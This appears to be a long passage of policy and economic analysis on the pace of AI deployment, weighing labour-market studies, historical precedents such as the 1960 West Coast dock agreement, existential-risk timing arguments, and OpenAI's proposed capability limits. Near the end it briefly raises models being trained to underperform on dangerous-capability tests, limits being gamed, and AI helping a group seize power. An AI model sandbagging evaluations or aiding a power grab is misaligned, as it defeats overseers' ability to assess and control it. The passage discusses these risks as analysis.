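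The conclusion also depends on treating GPT-2 as a usable product. OpenAI released it as a research model, and very few people used it for their jobs. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, AI reached 45 percent of workers in about three and a half years. The internet had reached only 26 percent after five years, so AI would be the fastest of the four. Counting from 1995 also makes the internet's spread look faster than it was, because people had used email and earlier networks for years before that. With either start date for AI, it is among the fastest general-purpose technologies to reach workers, but the time-use figures suggest that it has changed their work much less than the user counts imply.

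### Why job losses could come before new jobs

Esposito and Zhang also built a model to explain why a technology might reduce employment before increasing it. A software company can cut hours of labour as soon as an AI system answers support requests well enough. To sell more software and hire again, the company has to find customers and expand distribution, which takes longer. An entrepreneur with an idea for a product that AI makes possible needs even more time, because they have to build and sell the product before it supports many jobs.

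In the model, existing firms expand according to

$\dfrac{dq}{dt} = \lambda\,(q^* - q)$

where $q$ is a product's current output, $q^*$ is the output the firm would choose if it could expand at once, and $\lambda$ is the speed of expansion. In the main version, $\lambda$ is 0.2 a year, so a firm with a fixed target closes half of the gap in about three and a half years. They then suppose that AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and vary how long the improvement takes to arrive.

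| Time the improvement takes | Largest fall in total paid hours |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5–4.6% |
| Two years | 1.1–1.9%, if firms expand slowly |
| Seven years | no more than 0.6% |

With the main value of $\lambda$, hours return to their starting level after about three years if the improvement is sudden. If the improvement takes seven years, hours fall by only 0.23 percent and recover by about year seven. The same technology therefore does much less temporary damage when it arrives slowly, because firms can expand and launch new products while automation is still under way.

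This supports the argument about speed, but the size of the effect depends on the size of the improvement and the speed of expansion, which Esposito and Zhang assumed rather than measured. The model also treats the population as a single household that shares all income, so it leaves out displaced workers who wait in a queue, take worse work or give up. Including them would probably make the sudden transition look worse.

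The early history of computers fits the first part of the model's sequence. Between 1978 and 1982, existing firms lost more employment in industries more exposed to automation. An additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a loss of about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 employment. New firms later seemed to add more jobs in those industries, but the estimates for 1998 are too imprecise to establish that employment recovered.

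Esposito and Zhang examined 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Existing workplaces in industries more exposed to AI had not lost significantly more jobs than those in less exposed ones, and new workplaces had not added more. Their model predicts almost no visible effect at this stage if AI's gains take seven years to arrive, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. A sudden improvement of the size they modelled fits the data much less well, because it would have cut hours by more than 4 percent within a year.

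### Danish workers and Danish employers

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to Denmark's official records of employment and pay, which are unusually good, and compared workers who had adopted AI chatbots with those who had not, before and after the chatbots appeared. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

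Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, studied employers instead in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. Because firms that adopt AI tend to be larger than others, they compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. Employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 fell further below trend than at firms that did not use it, by 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. The gap came entirely from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages did not change. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

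Both results can be right. When a firm stops filling vacancies, its existing staff keep the same hours and pay, so the loss falls on people it would otherwise have hired. Humlum and Vestergaard's data also end earlier, when the effect on firms would have been smaller.

The losses at these firms were too small to show up in national employment figures. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, suggested that people who might have joined these firms had found jobs elsewhere. Many young women who might have become telephone operators found other jobs when exchanges became automatic, but the Danish study does not show what happened to the people these firms didn't hire.

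### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of harm from AI concerns young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. They compared employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with employment in occupations where it can do fewer.

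By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as employment of other people their age. For example, if 100,000 young people had worked in exposed occupations at the start and employment of their peers had then grown by 10 percent, matching that growth would have brought the exposed group to 110,000. A 19 percent gap would leave it at about 89,000. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

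The gap has widened steadily since August 2025. It comes mainly from less hiring, as in Denmark, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly helps people do their work. Base pay has not adjusted much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics proposed other causes, including higher interest rates, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and the growth of remote work. The 2026 version answers some of these objections by showing that the gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and exposure to interest rates. Other problems are harder to dismiss: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative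 AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no similar rise in unemployment. In June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work, their unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment.

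Unemployment doesn't measure employment in particular occupations. A graduate who wanted to become a programmer but took a job in a shop would widen Brynjolfsson's gap without adding to unemployment, and might still lose a good deal of income. But the result makes it unlikely that AI had already left large numbers of graduates unable to find any work.

Surveys of employers also show few job losses so far. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.0 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 percent said AI had increased it (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). These answers may miss reduced hiring, because a manager who never advertised a post might not count it as a reduction. Executives expect more change soon. Nearly 6,000 of them, surveyed in four countries, predicted on average that AI would cut their firms' employment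 by 0.7 percent over three years (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues 2026, *Firm Data on AI*).

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compared how much the American mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with how much it changed in the 33 months after computers and the internet began to spread through workplaces. The mix was changing only about one percentage point more than in the early internet years, and the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. This measure is similar to Deming and colleagues' occupational churn and equally poor as a guide to harm. It would also barely register a decline confined to people in their early twenties.

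### A conference receives twice as many papers

Employment records don't show the strain AI puts on institutions that depend on people's time. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Researchers submit proofs, and other experts volunteer to judge whether they are correct and important. The effort of writing a serious paper used to limit how many the reviewers received.

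AI has weakened that limit. The committee for the 2027 conference wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it had become much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026. If each paper needs three reviews, the number of reviews rises from 2,400 to about 5,000 in a year, and the number of experts able to write them cannot grow nearly that fast.

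The committee responded with experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so a careless paper can damage their reputations. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, so AI could increase the number of papers reviewers can handle as well as the number submitted.

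The new rules came quickly compared with American accident compensation laws, which Ogburn thought took the states half a century to pass. But a small committee could change the rules for its own annual conference without persuading a legislature. Problems the committee cannot solve are already spreading to other institutions. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to consider a candidate's earlier works plus at most three from July 2026 onward, and to test how well candidates understand them.

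It is too early to call this a serious harm. Some of the extra papers may contain valuable results that nobody could have proved before, and nobody has measured whether the new rules keep out bad work or discourage good work. Still, the example shows that AI can overload an institution well before it changes how most people work.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will keep AI's spread gradual, however fast its capabilities improve. A model that does well on a test still has to be made into a reliable product, and then people have to learn to use it and firms have to reorganise around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, developers also have to gain real-world experience slowly enough to keep the damage tolerable. Like Paul David, they note that factory owners took decades to redesign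 their buildings around electric motors. They also object to comparing technologies by number of users, because consulting a chatbot once a week is a much smaller degree of adoption than spending thousands of dollars on a computer.

The opposing view is that AI can do much of the reorganising itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records. In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems as capable as human workers would be easier to take on than people, because they could read all of a company's documents within minutes and a firm could copy one that had already proved itself, avoiding the risk of a bad hire. He thought adoption was slow at the time because of what the models still could not do.

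Current figures partly support both sides. AI's capability has grown far faster than its depth of use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Bick and colleagues also found low use in clerical jobs that AI seems well suited to, and suggest that privacy and compliance rules may partly explain this. But some workers start using AI before their employers do. In the Census Bureau's survey, workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more new businesses in the industries where AI is most useful to founders.

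Use at work is also accelerating. It rose by about 10 percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after rising by less than 2 over the previous three quarters. This could mean that better models are overcoming the obstacles, but adoption that follows an ordinary S-curve also speeds up until its midpoint. The share of work hours spent using AI is a better test. If Patel is right, it should rise steeply as models come to match people in more jobs. If it keeps growing by about a percentage point a year while models keep getting much more capable, institutions are probably the main limit.

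### What the data can settle so far

Payroll data and national surveys rule out a sudden collapse in employment up to the middle of 2026, but they cannot distinguish a gradual decline of a fraction of a percent from no effect. Most of the labour data also predate the models that scored highest on the freelance test in November 2026, so they mainly measure the effects of weaker systems.

The data are even weaker on whether the speed of AI's spread is causing the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations by how exposed they are to AI, and Bonin and colleagues compare firms that adopted it with firms that did not, so neither isolates the effect of speed. Bick and colleagues now publish rates of AI use by occupation and task. Researchers could combine these with payroll records to compare similar workers in occupations where use rose at different speeds. The comparison would still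 be difficult, because occupations that adopt AI quickly, such as those in finance and computing, tend to give workers more freedom over how they work and may differ in how easily those workers find other jobs.

Such a study would also need to follow people's earnings into the 2030s. The people most likely to have been hurt so far are those in their early twenties whom employers did not hire, and a year without the right job may matter little over a career or may lower their pay for decades.

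## What the evidence implies for the pace of AI deployment

People who want AI to arrive more slowly may have different policies in mind. A government or an AI company could slow the research that makes AI systems more capable. A company could release a finished system in stages, starting with a small group of users. A government could tax firms that automate work, or set a schedule for when they may do so. It could instead leave the technology unrestricted and raise adjustment capacity by helping more displaced people into new jobs each year. These policies protect people from different harms and delay different benefits.

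### What each policy would protect and delay

Raising adjustment capacity has the best support, at least in theory, and it delays none of AI's benefits. In Levy Yeyati's model, doubling that capacity lowers the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption to below 4.1 percent, the middle of his estimates for AI, so a country that prepares could be right to adopt AI at a pace that would otherwise be too fast. It also cuts the harm that each person displaced at the peak does to others in the queue from 1.29 to 0.31 years of average earnings.

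Helping displaced workers costs public money, and governments may waste some of it. Targeted programmes have a poor record, and nobody has measured how many people the American economy can absorb into new jobs in a year. Threshing machines and dial telephones did less harm where other employers were hiring, so avoiding a recession during the transition might do as much good as new training courses.

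A temporary tax on automation also has good theoretical support. Lehr and Restrepo recommend a rate of roughly 5 to 10 percent, which protects workers in disrupted jobs at little cost to everyone else. Slowing adoption by much more would be expensive. Compared with his fast path, Levy Yeyati's slow path loses output equal to about six years of the full productivity gain, ignoring discounting. If AI eventually raises output per worker by 4.1 percent, that is about a quarter of one year's output. The case for restraint is stronger when adoption is already fast. Shortening the main part of the transition again, from 4.4 years to 2.2, would require a gain of 11.0 percent on the welfare measure to be worthwhile, which is more than any of his three estimates.

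If a government can delay a technology, businesses will lobby it to delay their competitors. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) examined 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. They reasoned that a new technology provokes lobbying only if it threatens an older one that is nearly as good. Technologies with such a rival did spread more slowly than others in countries where politicians could easily block them, such as those with military governments or weak courts. The evidence is indirect because Comin and Hobijn did not measure lobbying itself, but it suggests that a tax with a fixed end date would be safer than letting officials decide case by case who may automate.

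The best argument for staged release is that it helps people discover harm, as Facebook's college-by-college launch did. But it also makes people in the later stages wait. A six-month delay matters little for a better writing assistant but could matter a great deal for a system that diagnoses cancer. There is less reason to expect staging to prevent job losses. Young women starting work did about as well in large cities, where AT&T converted one telephone exchange at a time, as in smaller cities that converted all at once.

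Slowing capability research has the weakest support from evidence on transition harm, and the case for it rests mainly on the risk of catastrophe. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, slower invention lowered welfare in both American cases. Slower research also delays every benefit, including medical discoveries that displace nobody. Firms use AI far less deeply than its present capability allows, so a pause in research might do little for workers for several years.

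### The 1960 dock agreement

On the docks of the American West Coast, workers and employers negotiated over machines before most of the machines arrived. The longshoremen, who loaded and unloaded ships, had won control of hiring in the 1930s and used it to protect jobs. No sling of cargo could weigh more than 2,100 pounds. Each hatch had eight men, though often only four worked at a time. Longshoremen had to move cargo that arrived on a pallet onto another pallet before loading it. These rules held back mechanisation, and by the late 1950s freight was shifting from coastal ships to trucks.

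In October 1960 the union gave up most of the rules. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could introduce labour-saving machines, change working methods and stop hiring unnecessary men, but they could not make any one man's workload onerous. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided.

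In return, employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed the men's weekly pay if new methods reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for early retirement and for death and disability benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977) reports that employers could not lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity.

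The agreement therefore sped up mechanisation while slowing displacement. Output per hour rose by about 30 percent in two years, according to an estimate cited in Kagan's *How Much Does Law Matter?* (1989). The estimate allows for changes in technology and cargo, so the gain came mostly from ending the old rules. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen fell much more gradually, by 31 percent over seventeen years, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Retirement alone would have removed about 42 percent of a workforce with forty-year careers in that time, so employers and the union could shrink the trade by restricting recruitment.

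They were also lucky, because trade grew enormously. Kagan's figures show how much this mattered:

| West Coast ports | 1960 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled | 28 million tons | 135 million tons |
| Labour per ton | 0.83 hours | 0.09 hours |
| Total labour (tons × hours per ton) | 23 million hours | 12 million hours |
| Labour cost per ton, not adjusted for inflation | $3.35 | $2.78 |

If trade had stayed at its 1960 level, 1985 methods would have required only about 2.5 million hours of work. Retirement could not have absorbed a fall that large, and the fund would have run out.

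Employers gained most in the early years. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, Carlsson estimates that the industry saved about $200 million during the first contract, roughly seven times what it paid into the fund. Older longshoremen also did well, since those with long service could retire with a $7,920 bonus. Trade was so busy during the Vietnam War that the guarantee of weekly pay was hardly tested, and $13 million remained in the fund in 1966. The union paid it out at $1,200 a man. Longshoremen's hourly pay rose from about 25 percent above the manufacturing average in 1960 to 77 percent above it in 1986.

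The agreement covered only men who were fully registered in 1960, which excluded the "B men", a second tier of regular workers, and the casual labourers hired by the day. In *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account, Weir (1967) writes that B men did the heaviest work in the ships' holds and paid dues but could not vote. Their labour helped finance bonuses they could not receive. In 1963 the union and employers expelled 82 of them after secret hearings. Most were black, and their legal battle lasted seventeen years, according to Lim, a historian of the dispute. Weir also reports that the accident rate rose by 20 percent in the agreement's first year, while the East Coast rate fell slightly.

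Over a third of the union's members voted against the agreement. Eric Hoffer, a writer then working as a longshoreman, objected that his generation had no right to sell working conditions it had inherited. His objection also applies to AI. Employers who adopt AI have so far mostly reduced hiring, so the people most likely to have lost out are young people who were never hired. A deal modelled on the dockworkers' agreement would protect older workers who already have jobs. It could even make the young worse off if firms kept a promise of no layoffs by recruiting fewer people.

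The peace did not last either. Containers, which let a crane lift a whole truckload at once, spread in the late 1960s and raised the question of who should pack them. *Wage Chronology*, a 1974 supplement from the same bureau, describes a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in 1971–72. The strike ended with a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men and, this time, 18 hours for B men.

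The bargain was possible because the American union covered every significant port on the West Coast, so employers could not escape it by moving. In Genoa, the union and the local government kept out container cranes for years, and shipping companies took their cargo to Livorno, Marseilles and Rotterdam. Dutch dockworkers also had to moderate their demands because ships could go to Antwerp or Hamburg. West Coast employers could pass on the cost of the bargain, though, and Kagan puts the charge for handling a container there at about 25 percent more than in Rotterdam.

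### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Some of AI's harms may be unknown, which could be a reason to adopt it slowly even if nobody loses a job. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make this argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but might cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

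In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is usually to adopt a technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the damage from a disaster would be proportional to the technology's power, a technology that improves faster can be worth adopting more slowly, because society would lose more if it couldn't stop using it. Unregulated firms adopt too soon when they would not pay for all of the damage. A single rule for every industry helps but generally isn't enough, because industries differ in how much harm they could do.

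The economist Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the conclusion depends on how people learn about harms. If they discover harms mainly by using AI, waiting teaches them little and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. Faster adoption is more attractive if people can stop using AI once they find a problem.

Waiting reveals little about whether a technology is dangerous if few people use it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, its danger would be discovered at a rate of 20 percent a year if everyone used it. After five years of universal use with no sign of danger, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 3.9 percent. If only 5 percent of people use it and the rate of discovery falls in proportion, the chance falls only to 9.6 percent after the same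 five years. Turkish readers likewise learned little about printing during the Ottoman Empire's long delay in adopting it.

Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on the harm. Many harms to individual users can be detected in a small group. Facebook seems to have raised the number of depressed students from about 25 to 27 in every hundred. A randomised trial with about 7,500 people in each group would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, without first enrolling hundreds of millions of users. For harms of this kind, staged release offers most of the learning Gans wants with much less of the exposure that worries Acemoglu and Lensman.

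Other harms appear only once AI is widely used. A trial can't show what happens to wages when most firms automate at once, or to courts and scientific journals when everyone can produce documents easily. Gans's argument is stronger here, but it depends on governments acting on what they learn. Congress took decades to act on the well-known danger of coupling railroad cars. Very rare disasters are even harder to address this way, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself.

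### Risks that leave no second chance

Transition harm is usually limited, and a society can compensate for some of it. A displaced clerk can receive a pension, and the clerk's children can enter another trade. But a large enough catastrophe could kill everyone or permanently remove people's power to shape the future. Philosophers call either outcome an existential catastrophe. An argument about how fast to deploy AI that is based on one kind of harm may not apply to the other.

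MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask what would happen if AI that can do research compressed a century of progress into a decade. To illustrate, they imagine the century from 1925 happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would begin in October 1926, and the first bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within a day "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

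The danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe comes from unequal acceleration, because people would still think, argue and learn at their old speed. They compare it to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. Under unequal acceleration, governments might have too little time to deal with new weapons, AI systems that help a small group seize power, and claims on resources in space. Polanyi made the same argument about change and adjustment, but about villagers instead of governments.

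MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not claiming that faster progress would be worse overall. They mainly recommend preparing, for example by designing institutions early and building AI tools that help people make decisions. Such preparation raises adjustment capacity in advance, which did more good in Levy Yeyati's model than expanding it late.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give the best-developed argument that faster progress can lower total risk. If each level of technology brings a certain yearly risk, moving faster through the dangerous levels means fewer years of exposure. Growth also makes people richer, so they value extra consumption less and will give up more of it for safety.

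The first part of the argument can be written as

$R = \displaystyle\int \frac{\delta(A)}{v}\, dA$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ is the yearly risk at that level and $v$ is the speed of progress. The chance of a catastrophe at some point is $1 - e^{-R}$, and it falls as $v$ rises. For example, a century at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent carries a total risk of 39 percent. If progress were twice as fast, the dangerous period would last fifty years and the total risk would be 22 percent.

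This result depends on the yearly risk staying the same when progress speeds up. If rushing causes mistakes, it will rise. Suppose the yearly risk is $\delta(A)\,v^{c}$, where $c$ measures how strongly risk responds to speed. The total then becomes

$R = \displaystyle\int \delta(A)\, v^{\,c-1}\, dA$

Faster progress lowers total risk if $c$ is below 1 and raises it if $c$ is above 1. In the example, if doubling the speed tripled the yearly risk to 1.5 percent, the total risk over fifty years would be 53 percent, higher than the total over the slow century. Nobody has a good estimate of $c$ for AI. Moving faster may reduce the risk of nuclear war, which probably depends mostly on how long countries keep the weapons, but the risk of losing control of an AI system may depend more on whether safety research keeps up, which is a reason for caution.

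Slowing AI also differs from slowing technology in general. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay would give researchers longer to work on alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But a safe superintelligence, far more capable than any human, might reduce the risk from engineered diseases and other new technologies, so delaying it would leave people exposed to those risks for longer. Delay therefore tends to help if AI is the largest risk and to hurt if the other risks combined are larger.

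### How long people alive today should wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the question from the point of view of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now living will die without major medical advances. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence could extend that to about 1,400 years. Building it would then increase their expected lifespan unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 97 percent, because $(1 - 0.97) \times 1{,}400$ is 42, slightly more than the 40 years they would otherwise have.

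That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. A short delay is easier to justify. Just under 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, and people who die during a one-year delay lose their chance of a much longer life. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, this simple measure favors a year's delay when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety research is advancing quickly. Bostrom finds that the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

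His conclusion depends heavily on leaving out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had calculated that, for someone who counts all possible future lives equally, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Many people would accept some delay for their descendants' sake, but not an unlimited one. His conclusion also assumes that a successful superintelligence would extend nearly everyone's life, though access might be very unequal.

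### Where precedent helps and where it ends

History is a reasonable guide to work over the next few years. Workers' ages, the supply of other jobs and the speed of lawmaking will probably matter as they did before. History also suggests that well-organised workers can win a share of the gains, possibly at the expense of less organised ones.

The evidence becomes a less reliable guide if AI learns to do most jobs. Handloom weavers' children could work in factories and telephone operators could become secretaries because machines could not yet do that work. Levy Yeyati's model also assumes that displaced workers move into a part of the economy that the new technology is not automating. If that part became very small, extra retraining would help little, and people would need another source of income, such as public payments or shares in the companies that own the machines.

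No society has had to govern a technology that can take over the research that improves it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the cognitive work AI can do is growing over 500 times as fast as the cognitive work humans can do. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, but their record covers only a few countries and eighty years, and people can study it only because no full nuclear war has happened. Evidence about looms and railways can neither support nor refute claims about this kind of risk.

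### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

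This proposal would slow the development of AI capabilities, and its main strength is that it would apply to everyone. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its rivals and may not reduce the risk. If every company stops at the same point, each can spend time on safety without falling behind. The plan also ties the pace to evidence about safeguards, which fits Acemoglu and Lensman's argument better than a fixed delay would.

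A shared limit needs a measure that rivals can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a single number that takes little computation. It also tends to improve as developers train larger models on more text, so it can track a large part of general progress.

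Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, so he objected to the measure more than to the aim. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That training can make a model much better at writing software or doing research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so companies could stay within the limit while their systems became more dangerous.

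Kaplan's objection is serious, and it resembles the problem with measuring a technology's spread by counting its users. A single number is easy to agree on but may miss the change that matters. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would measure something closer to the harm, but they are harder to standardise, and a company might train its model to do badly on them. An agreement would probably need several measures and outside inspectors.

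### The antitrust suit and the case against slowing

Any such agreement faces a legal problem in the United States, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

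The subscribers' lawsuit raises a fair concern, whatever its legal merits. Companies that agree to slow down in the name of safety could also save money on research, keep prices high and shut out newcomers. Customers would pay for it, as shipping companies' customers paid for the dock agreement. But publicly calling for an industry to slow down is different from secretly dividing up a market, and a law that prevents competitors from discussing a shared danger could make that danger worse. Guidance from regulators might allow safety talks while keeping prices and product plans out of them. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

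Opponents of slowing also argue that delay withholds real benefits from people who have no say in it. The death of a patient waiting for a treatment to be approved is as permanent as a death caused by a dangerous product. In colonial India, failed harvests killed the most people in districts without railways. Supporters of delay can easily overlook such losses because nobody can name the people a treatment would have saved.

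Competition strengthens the case against one country slowing AI deployment alone. Companies elsewhere can continue, and they may take fewer precautions. The country that slowed would then lose the benefits of earlier deployment and still face the risk. Genoa's dockworkers kept cranes out of their port for a time but could not stop containers from reaching Milan by another route.

How far this applies depends on which activity a government tries to slow. AI research can move abroad fairly easily, so limits on it need broad international agreement to work. Some uses of AI are tied to a place, as dock work on the West Coast was. A hospital in Ohio cannot move abroad to automate its nursing, and a state government cannot move its benefit offices. A government could schedule adoption in services like these without losing them to a rival, though patients and claimants would wait longer for any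 improvements AI brought.
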